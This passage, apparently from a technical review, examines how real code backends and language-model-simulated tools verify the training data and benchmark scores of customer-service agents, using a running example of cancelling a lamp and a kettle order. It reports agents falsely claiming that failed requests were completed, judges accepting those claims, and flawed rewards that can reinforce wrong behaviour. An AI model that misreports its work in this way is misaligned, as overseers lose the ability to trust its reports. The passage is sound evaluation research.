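The checks are only roughly ordered by strength, because a trajectory can pass a strong check and fail a weaker one. Suppose the agent tries to cancel the kettle, receives an error and explains the problem to Ana. A filter that requires error-free calls drops this trajectory, although the final database is correct and the recovery is worth learning from. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) describes a τ-bench airline conversation that broke no policy rule but counted as faulty because the agent had called "think", which was not in its list of tools.

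Even the strongest checks measure only part of good service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and then rate the agent. The benchmark's reward was largely unrelated to their ratings of the interaction's quality.

### How APIGen-MT checks its data

*APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group at Salesforce produced the 5,000 conversations that later became the seeds for Simia-SFT. The pipeline creates and checks a task before language models act it out. A task consists of an instruction for the simulated customer, the tool calls a correct agent would make, and the information the customer should receive.

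A language model proposes the task, and a program checks that all its parts are present and that the calls are valid JSON. The execution check then runs each call in the τ-bench environment. It validates the tool names, argument names and data types, and records the calls' combined effect on the database as a list of changes.

For the policy check, the researchers turned the shop's and airline's rules into unit tests, short programs that each check one condition. The tests run on the record of executed calls, so they can also catch a call that is invalid only because of an earlier one.

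Next, several language models compare the list of changes with the customer's instruction and vote on whether the calls fulfil it. If a task fails, the model that proposed it receives the reasons and tries again, up to three times for the shop and five for the airline. With this feedback, 70% of tasks eventually passed, compared with 28% without it.

Suppose the model proposes a task in which Ana wants both orders cancelled, and it lists a correctly formatted cancel_order call for each. When the program runs the calls, the code rejects the kettle cancellation, so the list of changes contains only the lamp's new status and the $60 refund. The reviewing models can use this list to detect that the instruction wasn't fulfilled, without having to judge whether a shop can cancel a delivered order.

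In the second phase, GPT-4o plays the agent and talks with a simulated customer, with up to three attempts per task. The pipeline keeps a conversation only if the final database matches the one the planned calls produce and the agent gave the expected information. The policy tests cover only the planned calls. An agent that cancels the lamp before Ana agrees still ends with the right database, so its conversation enters the training data.

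Prabhakar and colleagues also join short tasks into longer ones. They skip the format and execution checks for the combined sequence because each part has already run on its own, but they repeat the policy tests because the parts can conflict. For example, one task might return an order that the other cancels. They need to repeat these tests because a call that succeeds in the initial state can fail after another write. Changing the lamp's delivery address works while the order is pending but not after it is cancelled.

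#### Whether the tools were real

Prabhakar and colleagues used language models for both the customer and the agent in APIGen-MT, but their 28 tools for reading or writing data were real Python functions from τ-bench. Liu and colleagues later wrote that APIGen-MT generates its data "via LLM simulation", which is true of the customer but not of the tools. The original paper's wording may have caused the confusion, since it says that the execution check "simulates" each call in a "simulated target environment". This evidently refers to τ-bench's code and database, as opposed to a live airline or shop.

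Code computed the tool outputs in the 5,000 seeds, but not in the 90,000 conversations that Li and colleagues generated from them. The generated conversations passed only format and tool-name checks, and nobody can replay them because there is no initial database. The execution and policy checks on the seeds therefore don't show that the tool results in the larger dataset are correct.

### What a simulator can refuse

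Execution checks are arguably weaker on simulated tools because four properties of a real backend become doubtful when a language model answers instead. A real backend can reject a call, its decision doesn't depend on the model that wrote the call, it gives the same answer on replay, and it leaves a state that a developer can inspect.

A tool's ability to reject a call matters most, because a check that can't fail provides no information. In real code, cancel_order(W200, G1) reads the kettle's status, finds "delivered" and returns an error. A simulator without that status has no basis for returning an error. The order number has the right form, both arguments are present, and the most common response to such a call is a confirmation.

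Simulated tools can reliably reject malformed calls. In *Simulate to Generalize* (2026), ordinary code checks the arguments before the language model receives the call. It returns an error for an unknown or missing parameter, a wrong type, a number outside its limits or an invalid e-mail address. The code accepts the text "42" where a tool expects a whole number, but it rejects a true-or-false value. The same malformed call always produces the same error, so a simulated tool can parse calls and check them against the schema as well as a real one.

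Some developers train the simulator to return errors. The training data for *GTM* (2025) includes calls with a wrong type, a missing parameter, an extra parameter or an unsuitable value. *MCP-Persona* (2026) runs deliberately invalid calls on live servers so that the simulator can learn from real error messages. Some of these calls combine parameters that are valid separately but contradict each other, such as booking a return flight that leaves before the outbound one.

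These categories describe faults in the call itself, and cancel_order(W200, G1) has none of them. The call is wrong only because the shop has already delivered the kettle. A simulator could pass a demanding test of error handling and still approve the cancellation.

Errors can also appear for reasons unrelated to the call. The simulator prompt in *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how well agents deal with failed calls, allows failures on request, with the type chosen at random. That suits the benchmark's purpose, but such errors would be a poor way to filter calls, because neither an error nor its absence would show whether a call was correct.

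To refuse the kettle's cancellation for the right reason, a simulator needs both the order's status and the rule about pending orders. Castellani and colleagues' simulator receives a description of the task's state, so it could do this only if that description included the kettle.

### Shared mistakes

The cancel_order code reads only its arguments and the database, so it makes the same decision about W200 whichever model calls it. A history-based simulator also reads the conversation. If the agent has just mistakenly told Ana that her kettle "hasn't shipped yet", the simulator can rely on that statement and return a success response, which then seems to confirm the mistake.

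The two models may also share a mistaken assumption, for example that customers can cancel an order within 14 days of delivery. Using a model from another company for the simulator probably helps but doesn't guarantee independence. In the test by Liu and colleagues, three models, each from a different company, objected to ordinary latitudes in valid wildlife observations.

Code isn't fully independent either. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks with written policies, found errors shared by the reference answers and the replay. If the same faulty program computes the expected result and later confirms it, the match doesn't show that the result is correct. In the kettle case, though, code would fail only if the line that tests the order's status had a bug, while a simulator could skip that test given only a plausible reason.

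### Replaying a call and inspecting the result

Because a real backend is deterministic, a successful replay shows that the recorded outputs came from this code and this initial state, and that nobody has altered them since. It doesn't show that the calls were the right ones. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark with emotional customers, used replay to validate its tasks' reference solutions. A manual review of all 580 tasks also found 101 that needed correction, about 17%.

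A simulator may fail a replay by responding differently to the same tool calls, even when nobody has altered the trajectory. If it passes, for example because it stores past responses, the replay shows only that its responses are stable, not that they are correct. A simulator that wrongly approves cancelling a kettle order every time would also pass.

*MIRAGE* (2026), which uses a language model in place of a software service during testing, compares simulated responses with real ones at two levels. The lower level requires the same sequence of status codes and the same fields with the same types of value. The higher level also requires the values to be right. If a simulated get_order wrongly returns "pending" for the kettle, the response passes at the lower level because the status field exists and contains text. If the simulated cancel_order then confirms the cancellation where the real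 service would return an error code, the conversation fails at both levels. A developer who compares only the structure of outputs would therefore catch the wrong confirmation but miss the wrong status that led to it.

When a tool call writes to a real database, a developer can check the record it was meant to change and compare every other record with its earlier state. APIGen-MT gets its list of changes this way. A simulated write leaves only the transcript or a state document written by a model, and the predicted state is often wrong even when the message in the transcript is correct. Another language model then has to judge the outcome by reading the conversation.

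### How many bad trajectories pass the filter

A simulator's wrong approvals let bad trajectories through. In an invented example, an agent produces 1,000 trajectories, and 300 of them contain an invalid write, such as canceling a delivered order. Real code that tests the relevant rules rejects all 300 and keeps the 700 valid trajectories. A simulator that wrongly accepts 20% of the invalid ones, and never rejects a valid one, keeps 760, of which 60 (about 8%) are bad.

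In general, let b be the share of trajectories with an invalid write, f the share of those that the simulator accepts, and r the share of valid trajectories that it wrongly rejects. The share of bad trajectories among those that pass is

q = b·f / (b·f + (1 − b)(1 − r)).

| Filter | Bad trajectories kept | Valid trajectories lost | Total kept | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that tests the rule | 0 | 0 | 700 | 0% |
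| Simulator, f = 5% | 15 | 0 | 715 | 2.1% |
| Simulator, f = 20% | 60 | 0 | 760 | 7.9% |
| Simulator, f = 20%, r = 10% | 60 | 70 | 690 | 8.7% |
| Simulator, f = 50% | 150 | 0 | 850 | 17.6% |
| Simulator that accepts every call | 300 | 0 | 1,000 | 30% |

The ratio (1 − r)/f measures how strongly a success counts as evidence that a call was valid, where r is the rate at which the simulator rejects valid calls and f is the rate at which it accepts invalid ones. At f = 20% and r = 0 the ratio is 5, so a success raises the odds that a trajectory is valid fivefold, from 700 against 300 to 700 against 60. A simulator that accepts everything has a ratio of 1, so a success doesn't change the odds. When code checks the rule, f is 0, so a success rules out a violation.

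The simulated check is still useful, since it removes 240 of the 300 bad trajectories in the main example. But f depends on which invalid calls the agent makes as well as on the simulator. Suppose 200 of the 300 bad trajectories contain an obvious mistake, such as a non-existent order number, and the simulator accepts 5% of these. The other 100 contain a mistake that the simulator tends to make too, and it accepts half of them. The check then keeps 10 trajectories with obvious mistakes and 50 with shared ones, again 60 in total. Shared mistakes rise from a third of the bad trajectories before the filter to five-sixths afterwards.

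A developer who tested this simulator only on obvious mistakes would measure f = 5% and expect 15 bad trajectories, a quarter of the true number. Errors made by corrupting the arguments of valid calls, like those used to train GTM, are probably much more like these obvious mistakes.

### What real code lets through

The table gives code a perfect score only because it assumes that the code tests the relevant rule. A real database will also accept a write that breaks company policy, such as the refund to Ana's credit card. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) counted 32 checks of policy rules or inputs in the tools for τ²-Bench's shop and 18 in those for its airline, although the airline has the more complicated policy. The airline policy includes the warning that "the API does not check" whether a customer is entitled to a cancellation or compensation. A successful airline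 cancellation therefore proves little about whether the agent should have made it.

In the shop, the code also determines some outcomes that the policy leaves open, such as whether a customer can still cancel an order after changing its items. The change moves the order out of the "pending" status, so the tools reject the cancellation for every agent. A simulator would have to generate an answer without this rule, and the answer might differ from one conversation to the next.

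Suppose that in the filter example, another 100 trajectories contain a write that the code accepts but the policy forbids. Real execution now keeps 700 trajectories, 100 of them bad (14%), and the simulator keeps 760, 160 of them bad (21%). If the simulator has the policy in its prompt and refuses half of the forbidden writes, it keeps 710, 110 of them bad (about 15%). In a domain where code enforces few rules, a simulator that applies the policy could filter nearly as well as real execution, or even better. But the agent would then train with a tool that warns it about policy breaches, which the company's real tool will not do.

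Code can also be wrong. If a programmer forgot to check the order's status, cancel_order would accept every delivered order, compared with the simulator's 20%. A replay wouldn't reveal the mistake. But this kind of bug affects all such orders in the same way, so one test is enough to expose it and correcting one line fixes it. A simulator's mistakes vary with the wording of the conversation, and a developer can't remove them all with one change.

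### Faulty tasks in τ-bench

A final-state check is reliable only if the goal state is correct, and auditors have found many faulty goal states in τ-bench. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

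The do-nothing agent succeeds because some customers ask for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, and so does doing nothing. If Ana had asked only to cancel the kettle, an agent that never replied to her could also have passed.

Zhu and colleagues say a benchmark needs task validity, meaning that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity, meaning that a positive result indicates success. For checks that compare states, they recommend including every state that a successful agent could reach, examining irrelevant records as well as relevant ones, and choosing goals that a trivial change can't achieve. APIGen-MT largely meets the last recommendation by building its tasks around writes, but as a result its data probably contains few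 conversations in which the agent should simply refuse.

The instructions and answer keys also have faults. *SABER* (2025) reports contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks, and shop customers who ask to pay "with the credit card" when they have several on file. It provides a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. The *Benchmark* page on Princeton HAL, a public site for comparing agents, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Princeton HAL also offers a subset with the other 26. Some of the removed answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights against policy. In the cancellation tasks, the code accepted a forbidden write and the final-state check rewarded it.

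A policy can also permit more than one answer. One airline rule forbids changes to basic economy flights, while another lets any passenger change cabin. The policy doesn't specify whether an agent may upgrade a basic economy passenger and then change the flight. Cao found that gaps like this affect seven of τ²-Bench's 50 airline tasks. Three models succeeded in 37% of attempts at these seven tasks and 51% of attempts at the rest.

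Seven tasks are too few to rule out that these tasks are simply harder. Cao argues that they aren't, because GPT-5, the strongest of the three on the other tasks, dropped the most, from 64.5% to 32.1%. The next version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, revised all seven tasks but kept the policy text the same. As a result, one task now permits the upgrade followed by a change, and another forbids it.

These audits seriously weaken the claim that a passed final-state check proves correct behaviour. They matter much less to the comparison between real and simulated tools, because the faults lie in goals, instructions and policies, which a simulated shop also needs. In most cases the code did what its programmers intended. The fixed environment also helped auditors find the faults. Cao could compare twelve attempts at each task, knowing that every attempt began with the same records. In a simulated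 shop, an auditor would first have to determine whether differences between attempts came from the agents or from inconsistent tool responses.

### How much a better simulator could prove

The strongest objection is that simulators given the full state and the tool's code never changed the state in the 20 rejected calls in Liu and colleagues' study. Some of those rejections depended on stored records, such as a security missing from an investment account, so the models were doing more than recognising malformed arguments.

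But 20 calls are too few to show that f is close to zero. A simulator that wrongly accepted 14% of invalid calls would have about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right. In the filter example, that rate would leave 42 bad trajectories among 742, or nearly 6%. The message can also be wrong even when the state is correctly left unchanged. For one rejected call, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the state unchanged but wrote "Workout scheduled successfully", and a filter that checks only the output would have counted this as a success.

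If a backend's code checks a rule, a successful call shows that the agent didn't break it, while the same success from a simulator only makes a violation less likely. If the code doesn't check the rule, even a successful call to a real backend doesn't show whether the agent followed it. Real execution therefore has the largest advantage for rules that shops like τ-bench's build into their tools, such as the rule about pending orders, and the smallest for rules about fares, compensation or consent.

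A developer can measure how much less likely a violation is after a successful call without building a backend. For the rule about pending orders, the developer only needs to write scenarios in which an order has clearly been delivered, ask the simulator to cancel it, and count the confirmations. About 300 such calls with no confirmations would show with 95% confidence that f is below 1%. The calls should come from the agent's own failed attempts and include the preceding conversation, because the simulator is most likely to make the same mistakes as the agent in those cases.

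## Judging the outcome without a database

A final-state check needs a final state, which a simulated shop doesn't store. In PayPal's environment, Chuang and colleagues instead have a language model guess what the database would contain. A second model compares this guess, called the proxy state, with the expected result. Their method, Proxy State-Based Evaluation, is probably the strongest case that a final-state check can work without a database.

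### Scenarios, tracker and judges

Each scenario has five fields. The table fills them in for Ana's two orders.

| Field | Content in Ana's case | Models that receive it |
|---|---|---|
| User goal | Cancel both orders, get the money on her credit card, learn the amount | User simulator, judges |
| User facts | Her name and order numbers; she accepts a gift-card refund if necessary | User simulator, judges |
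| System facts | W100 is a $60 lamp, pending; W200 is a $45 kettle, delivered; gift card G1 paid for both and holds $0 | Tool simulator, state tracker, judges |
| Expected final state | W100 cancelled, W200 delivered, $60 on G1 | Goal-completion judge |
| Expected agent behaviour | Refuses to cancel the kettle, explains the refund, asks before cancelling the lamp | Goal-completion judge |

The researchers wrote 208 such scenarios about shopping and account management. The agent can query the account tools, query the shopping tools or send the customer a message. For each query q, the tool simulator writes an output

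r = f_tool(s₀, s̃, q),

where s₀ stands for the system facts and s̃ for the current proxy state. After each tool call, the state tracker produces a new guess,

s̃ₜ = f_state(τ≤ₜ),

where τ≤ₜ is the entire conversation up to call t, including tool calls and outputs. StateGen's state manager, by contrast, updates its previous document. Chuang and colleagues chose to reread everything because errors in step-by-step updates can accumulate. A tracker that rereads the conversation can miss Ana's refund once and still find it the next time.

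However, rereading doesn't remove every lasting error. If the tool simulator has already used a wrong proxy state to write an output, that output stays in the transcript. The last reading, which determines the score, also covers the most text.

The tracker may update the proxy state after a write only if the tool output reports success. An agent that tells Ana it has cancelled the lamp without calling a tool should therefore get no credit.

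The conversation ends when the simulated customer considers the goal fulfilled, or after ten turns. The goal-completion judge then compares the final proxy state and the agent's messages with the scenario. It can decide that the agent completed the goal, that the customer caused a failure, or that the agent caused a failure. A separate judge looks for information that the simulated tools or customer made up.

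### Where Ana's cancellation could go wrong

Suppose the agent asks the account tool for both orders. The simulator copies the records from the system facts, and the tracker leaves the proxy state unchanged. The agent explains why it can't cancel the kettle and asks Ana about the lamp. She agrees, and the agent sends the query "Cancel W100 and refund $60 to gift card G1". The simulator reports success, the tracker rereads the conversation and records both changes, and the judge finds that the result matches the expected state.

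If the simulator instead reports the kettle as pending, an agent that follows the policy may cancel it with Ana's consent. The tracker would record the cancellation, and the judge would find W200 cancelled when the scenario requires it to be delivered. The judge would catch an error, but none of its three verdicts assigns errors to the tool, so the most likely verdict is agent error. The hallucination judge might notice the false status, but the filter for training data uses only the goal-completion verdict.

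The tracker could also record the lamp's cancellation but omit the $60 refund. A correct agent would then fail unless the judge found the refund in the transcript. If the tracker instead recorded a refund that no tool had reported, an agent that never requested it would pass.

A mistake in the expected result is harder to catch, because the judge treats that result as correct. The example scenario in the PayPal paper appears to contain one. A customer with a $100 balance wants white running shoes she can afford, and she wants to add money if the balance is too low. In the expected result, the agent loads $200, bringing the balance to $300, but shows no shoes because all the running shoes cost more than $100. However, the catalogue has a white pair for $139, which she can afford after the top-up. A judge that applied the scenario literally would fail an agent for showing her that pair.

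### Agreement with human reviewers

The two experts who checked the hallucination judge also labelled goal completion in the same 50 conversations. According to the abstract, human–judge agreement "exceeds 90%". The appendix reports 82.7% for goal completion and 94.7% for each of the two kinds of hallucination. The abstract's figure may come from the average of these three, which is 90.7%, but the paper doesn't show the calculation.

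The appendix defines its figures as three-way agreement, the share of conversations in which both experts and the judge gave the same label. This is stricter than agreement between the judge and one expert, since a disagreement between the experts also counts against it. The goal-completion label is yes or no, so whenever the three reviewers don't all agree, exactly one of them is alone. Let j be the share of conversations in which the judge is alone and h the share in which one of the experts is. Then

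three-way agreement = 1 − j − h,

average judge–expert agreement = 1 − j − h/2.

If the judge and both experts agreed in 82.7% of cases, one of the three disagreed with the other two in the remaining 17.3%. The judge's average agreement with an expert is then between 82.7%, if the judge was always the one who disagreed, and about 91.4%, if it never was. A figure above 90% for goal completion is therefore possible, but only if the judge disagreed with both experts in at most one of the 50 conversations.

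The reported 82.7% can't be a share of 50 conversations, because 41 of 50 is 82% and 42 of 50 is 84%. It does equal 124 of 150, and 94.7% equals 142 of 150. Three reviewers form three pairs, which gives 150 comparisons over 50 conversations, so the figures may be average agreement between pairs. If so, all three reviewers agreed on goal completion in only 37 conversations (74%), and the judge's average agreement with an expert could not have exceeded 87%. This is only an inference from the arithmetic.

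As with the rare hallucinations, agreement means less if most conversations have the same label. The paper doesn't report the share of successes in the sample or correct the judges' agreement for chance. According to *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of language-model judges, studies of tool-calling agents typically report judge reliability as a single figure from a small sample, without separating easy tasks from hard ones.

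To check the tracker, three annotators examined 50 proxy states, each from just after a tool call. By majority vote, they judged 46 of them (92%) correct, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 98%. Agreement among the annotators was high, at 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This result is far better than the 10% to 23% that general-purpose models scored in Liu and colleagues' exact-match test on calls that changed the state. But PayPal's sample may include many lookups, which should leave the proxy state unchanged.

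Tracking may also be less accurate in long conversations, for which there are no separate validation results. One agent, Qwen3-30B, completed 74.75% of tasks that took one or two turns but only 42.75% of those that took five or more. Longer tasks are surely harder for the agent, but errors by the tracker or the judge could account for some of the difference.

The human reviewers had no database to consult either. If a simulated tool gave a wrong answer that the scenario didn't contradict, they had no more evidence of the error than the models did. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with images and tools, three annotators labelled 100 trajectories using a record of the actual database changes. With such a record, annotators can catch a conversation that seems plausible but doesn't match what happened in the database.

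### Other models as simulator and judge

In the default setup, one model plays the customer, the tools, the tracker and both judges. The published paper calls the model "GPT-5o", which may be a misprint for GPT-5. Chuang and colleagues repeated the test with two other setups. The table gives the percentage of goals that each agent completed.

| Agent | GPT-5o in all roles | GPT-5 as simulators and tracker, Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro in all roles |
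|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 85.76 | 75.78 | 86.59 |
| Qwen3-30B, fine-tuned | 77.34 | 71.89 | 79.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.08 | 65.79 | 70.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.74 | 62.22 | 68.61 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.64 | 53.75 | 64.59 |

The five agents rank in the same order in every setup. There is also no sign that Gemini favours its own family. With Gemini in all roles, the Gemini agent scored 5.5 points lower than in the default setup and fell further behind GPT-5. These results are good evidence that the ranking of these agents doesn't depend on one company's model.

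The completion rates are much less stable. In the mixed setup, every agent scored 5 to 12 points lower than in the default one, and GPT-5 fell from 85.76% to 75.78%. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a drop in all five scores. With 51 test scenarios and ten attempts at each, it would typically move a score by about two points, or somewhat more because attempts at the same scenario resemble each other. A company that required 80% before launching an agent would reject GPT-5 in the mixed setup but accept it in the other two.

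A simple model of the judge's errors shows how a ranking can survive when the rates don't. Let p be an agent's true success rate, f the share of its failures that the judge passes, and r the share of its successes that the judge fails. The measured rate is

m = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − f − r).

If f and r are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, a better agent always gets a higher score. With f = 20% and r = 5%, for example, true success rates of 70% and 60% become scores of 72.5% and 65%. But if the weaker agent's failures are more convincing and the judge passes 40% of them, its score rises to 73%, above the better agent's 72.5%.

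Agents differ in how convincing their failures are. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,730 failed τ²-Bench conversations from eight model families. GPT-5.2 falsely claimed to have completed the request in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%, the lowest and highest rates. Judges tended to accept these confident claims as evidence of success. PayPal's tracker may reduce this effect by concentrating on tool outputs, but even if it ranks five agents correctly, it could still misrank a sixth with a more persuasive style.

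Small gaps between agents also deserve caution. The fine-tuned Qwen model leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.3 points in the default setup and by 9.4 points with Gemini in all roles. The lead varies too much for a developer to say how much better the Qwen model is.

### When all the models share a mistake

Suppose Ana's real shop can't cancel an order once the warehouse has printed its shipping label, even if the status is still "pending". The scenario doesn't mention labels, so the tool simulator confirms the agent's cancellation request because pending orders can normally be cancelled. The tracker records the cancellation and the judge finds the expected final state, so every check passes even though the real shop would have rejected the call.

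The components don't test the belief independently. The tracker accepts the tool's report of success, and the judge relies on the tracker's state and the same transcript. If the person who wrote the scenario also didn't know the rule, the expected result contains the same mistake. Human reviewers who read the conversation would probably agree with the judge, so measuring agreement between them would not reveal the problem.

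An explicit expected state limits this circularity. If all the models assume that a shop can refund a gift-card purchase to any card, they may approve a refund to Ana's credit card. But the scenario requires $60 on G1, so a judge that compares the states correctly must fail the agent. Shared beliefs are most dangerous where the scenario doesn't specify the expected result, or where its author has made the same assumption. A scenario written by someone who knows the real order system is therefore a stronger safeguard than another language model.

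Chuang and colleagues argue that their cross-model test excludes "circular bias from a single-family generation-evaluation setup". The stable ranking supports this for comparisons between the five agents, but the completion rates may still be biased. With Gemini as the judge, every agent scored 5 to 11 points higher when Gemini was also the simulator and tracker than when GPT-5 filled those two roles.

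Judges that overlook mistakes typical of their own model family would produce this pattern. It could also arise if Gemini simulates an easier shop or misreads proxy states written by GPT-5. A fourth setup, with Gemini as simulator and tracker and GPT-5 as judge, would help distinguish these explanations. Low scores there would point to leniency within a family, while high scores would suggest that Gemini's shop is easier.

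Models from different companies often share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those with the same developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models' errors also correlate with those of another type of automatic judge, including when the products come from different vendors.

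Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. For ten judges it gives 10 / 2.89 ≈ 3.5, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Shared errors can also affect comparisons. In up to 28% of the cases they examined, one system appeared significantly better than another only when the analysis ignored the correlation.

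The authors' other reply explains what they mean by "verifiable", a word in the paper's title. They mean "structured, auditable evaluation" based on explicit scenario constraints and proxy states, not verification against a deterministic ground truth. The claim is reasonable in this narrower sense. A reviewer can open Ana's proxy state, see that it lists $60 on G1 and trace the entry to a tool output, which a judge's verdict alone would not allow. The reviewer still can't verify that a real shop would have made the refund.

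### Tests against a real database

τ²-Bench has a real database, so researchers can use it to measure how often a judge that reads only the conversation is wrong. Im (2026) did this with 2,160 airline and retail conversations in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. Although GPT-4.1-mini, the main judge, gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases, it agreed with the benchmark's own score in only 56.2% and passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed.

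On a sample of 120 conversations, weighted to represent the whole set, the benchmark's score matched human labels of task correctness 82% of the time, against 58% for the judge. The sample included 11 conversations in which the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation it should have left alone. The main judge passed all 11, and the strongest judge passed six. When the strongest judge also received the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the correct conversations.

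These judges had a harder task than PayPal's because they did not receive the expected final state. Im also tried a rule that compared the tool log with one fact from the answer key, whether the task called for any change to the database. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes without a language model. This supports PayPal's decision to specify the expected outcome, since even a small part of it can expose errors that a judge misses in a polite conversation. However, the rule relied on a log from real tools, and a simulated tool may report a change that a real one would have refused.

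Information about the task doesn't help if the judge fails to use it. Advani gave judges the complete τ²-Bench task specification and measured their AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false claim of success as more suspicious than a random real success. Guessing would give 0.5. The best judge reached 0.632 with the specification and 0.640 in a test without it. PayPal's method adds a separate proxy state, which may focus the judge on the records instead of the agent's wording. Neither study tested that combination.

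A developer could test this approach on τ²-Bench by running the real tools but hiding the database from the tracker and the judge. Comparing each proxy state with the real database would give the tracker's error rate, and comparing the verdicts would give f and r for each agent. Repeating the test with simulated tools would show how many errors those tools add.

A developer can plant errors with known answers even without a backend. Castellani and colleagues tested their judge of individual tool responses partly on deliberately mismatched calls and responses. It was right in 680 of 698 cases that they had checked by hand or could grade automatically. For Ana's shop, a developer could take a correct conversation, remove the $60 from the cancellation's output and check whether the tracker still adds it to the gift card. Such tests can measure how often the models miss a known mistake, but they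 can't reveal a rule of the real shop that the developer doesn't know.

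## Generated code and databases in place of simulated tools

A language model can write a tool's code once instead of writing each of its outputs. An ordinary program then computes every result from a stored database, as in τ-bench, although no engineer has built the shop. Many papers from 2026 take this approach. For Ana's shop, the model might generate this Python function:

```python
def cancel_order(order_id, refund_to):
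    order = orders.get(order_id)
    if order is None:
        return "Error: no such order"
    if order["status"] != "pending":
        return "Error: only pending orders can be cancelled"
    order["status"] = "cancelled"
    balances[refund_to] += order["total"]
    return f"{order_id} cancelled, ${order['total']} refunded to {refund_to}"
```

The function rejects both the nonexistent order W300 and the delivered kettle, whatever the conversation contains. Because every tool uses the same records, the lost writes and unstable reads found in simulated shops can't occur. If each rollout starts from a fresh copy of the database, the same calls also return the same outputs across rollouts.

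Code can still be wrong, but it is wrong in the same way every time. If the model had left out the line that changes the balance, every rollout would report a refund and leave Ana's gift card empty. If it had left out the status check, every attempt to cancel the kettle would succeed. In reinforcement learning, such an error adds no noise when rollouts are compared, but it can reliably train the agent to follow a false rule. If the reward depends on Ana getting what she asked for, rollouts that cancel a delivered order will always score higher.

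The function above also mishandles card numbers that aren't in the database. If the agent passes one, the program marks the lamp as cancelled and then crashes before paying the refund. A database can prevent this by treating both changes as one transaction, so that if the second fails, the first is undone. Unrealistic data can cause trouble even when the code is right. If the model fills the shop with only pending orders, the status test will never reject an agent's request.

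### Two pipelines that generate environments

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a pipeline developed at the data company Snowflake and the University of North Carolina. GPT-5 expanded the names of 100 popular websites into 1,000 descriptions of services that create and change records, such as shops and booking systems. For each service, it wrote ten tasks, a database with the tables those tasks need, sample records, and the tools, in that order. Writing the tasks first makes missing records less likely, because a task about cancelling a lamp order requires GPT-5 to create a record of that order.

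After each stage, a program runs the new component and returns any error message to GPT-5, which gets up to five attempts. More than 85% of components worked on the first attempt. But the loop mainly catches code that crashes. The finished environment has to start and list its tools, and a shop environment would do both even if its cancel_order tool didn't check the order's status. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the loop corrects errors "without deeper semantic validation".

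*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang et al., 2026) also tests how the tools behave. Its pipeline draws topics for the environments from existing collections of tool-use tasks and writes each environment as a Python program. One language model then sends 100 calls to the environment, some deliberately invalid, such as a request to delete a file that doesn't exist. A second model reads the tool's source code, the output and the change in state, and judges whether the tool behaved as expected. The pipeline keeps an environment if at least 85% of the calls pass.

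| | Agent World Model | EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 1,000 | 191 |
| Tasks | 10,000 | about 7,000 |
| Tools per environment | 35.1 | 18.6 |
| Lines of code per environment | 1,985 | 662 |
| Where the state resides | SQL database | Python object |
| Test of the finished code | It starts and lists its tools | 85 of 100 calls behave as expected |
| Cost | about $0.57 per environment, with tasks | about $1.02 per environment, plus $0.06 per task |

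An environment can pass the 85% threshold with broken tools. If the tester spreads its calls evenly, each tool in an average EnvScaler environment receives about five, and two tools could fail every time while the environment still scored about 89%. The second model might also overlook a rule missing from a tool's code, because it judges the tool partly by reading that code.

Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 environments from each pipeline. The models found bugs in 74% and 83% of Agent World Model's environments, and in 88% and 83% of EnvScaler's. Many of these bugs affect only a few tools or unusual inputs, so the share of tasks that the environment blocks is more informative. That share was 12% to 14% for Agent World Model and 47% to 57% for EnvScaler.

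That comparison comes from one of the two competitors. Song and colleagues report that a model gave their tools average scores above 8.5 out of 10 for correctness and robustness, and that its ratings agreed closely with manual ones. Both findings could be true, since a shop with correct tools can still lack a tool or record that a task requires.

By manual inspection, 44% of the bugs in Agent World Model come from unusual inputs that the code doesn't handle, like the unknown card number in cancel_order, and another 14% from writes that conflict with the database's constraints. About 4% of training rollouts hit an error in the environment. A missing policy rule wouldn't raise that figure, because a forbidden call would run without an error.

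### Training with code and with a simulator

Wang and colleagues also compared the two approaches directly. They trained three Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning in 526 of the generated environments, then repeated the training with the same tasks and tools but with GPT-5 simulating the environment's responses.

A separate experiment tested the reward by giving the judge, a language model, only the transcript. The tools still ran as code. Agent World Model normally also gives the judge a program's report on what changed in the database. The table shows the percentage of τ²-Bench tasks each model completed, averaged over four runs.

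| Model | Before training | GPT-5 as simulator | Code, judge sees transcript only | Code, judge also sees database changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.83 | 13.67 | 15.65 | 22.57 |
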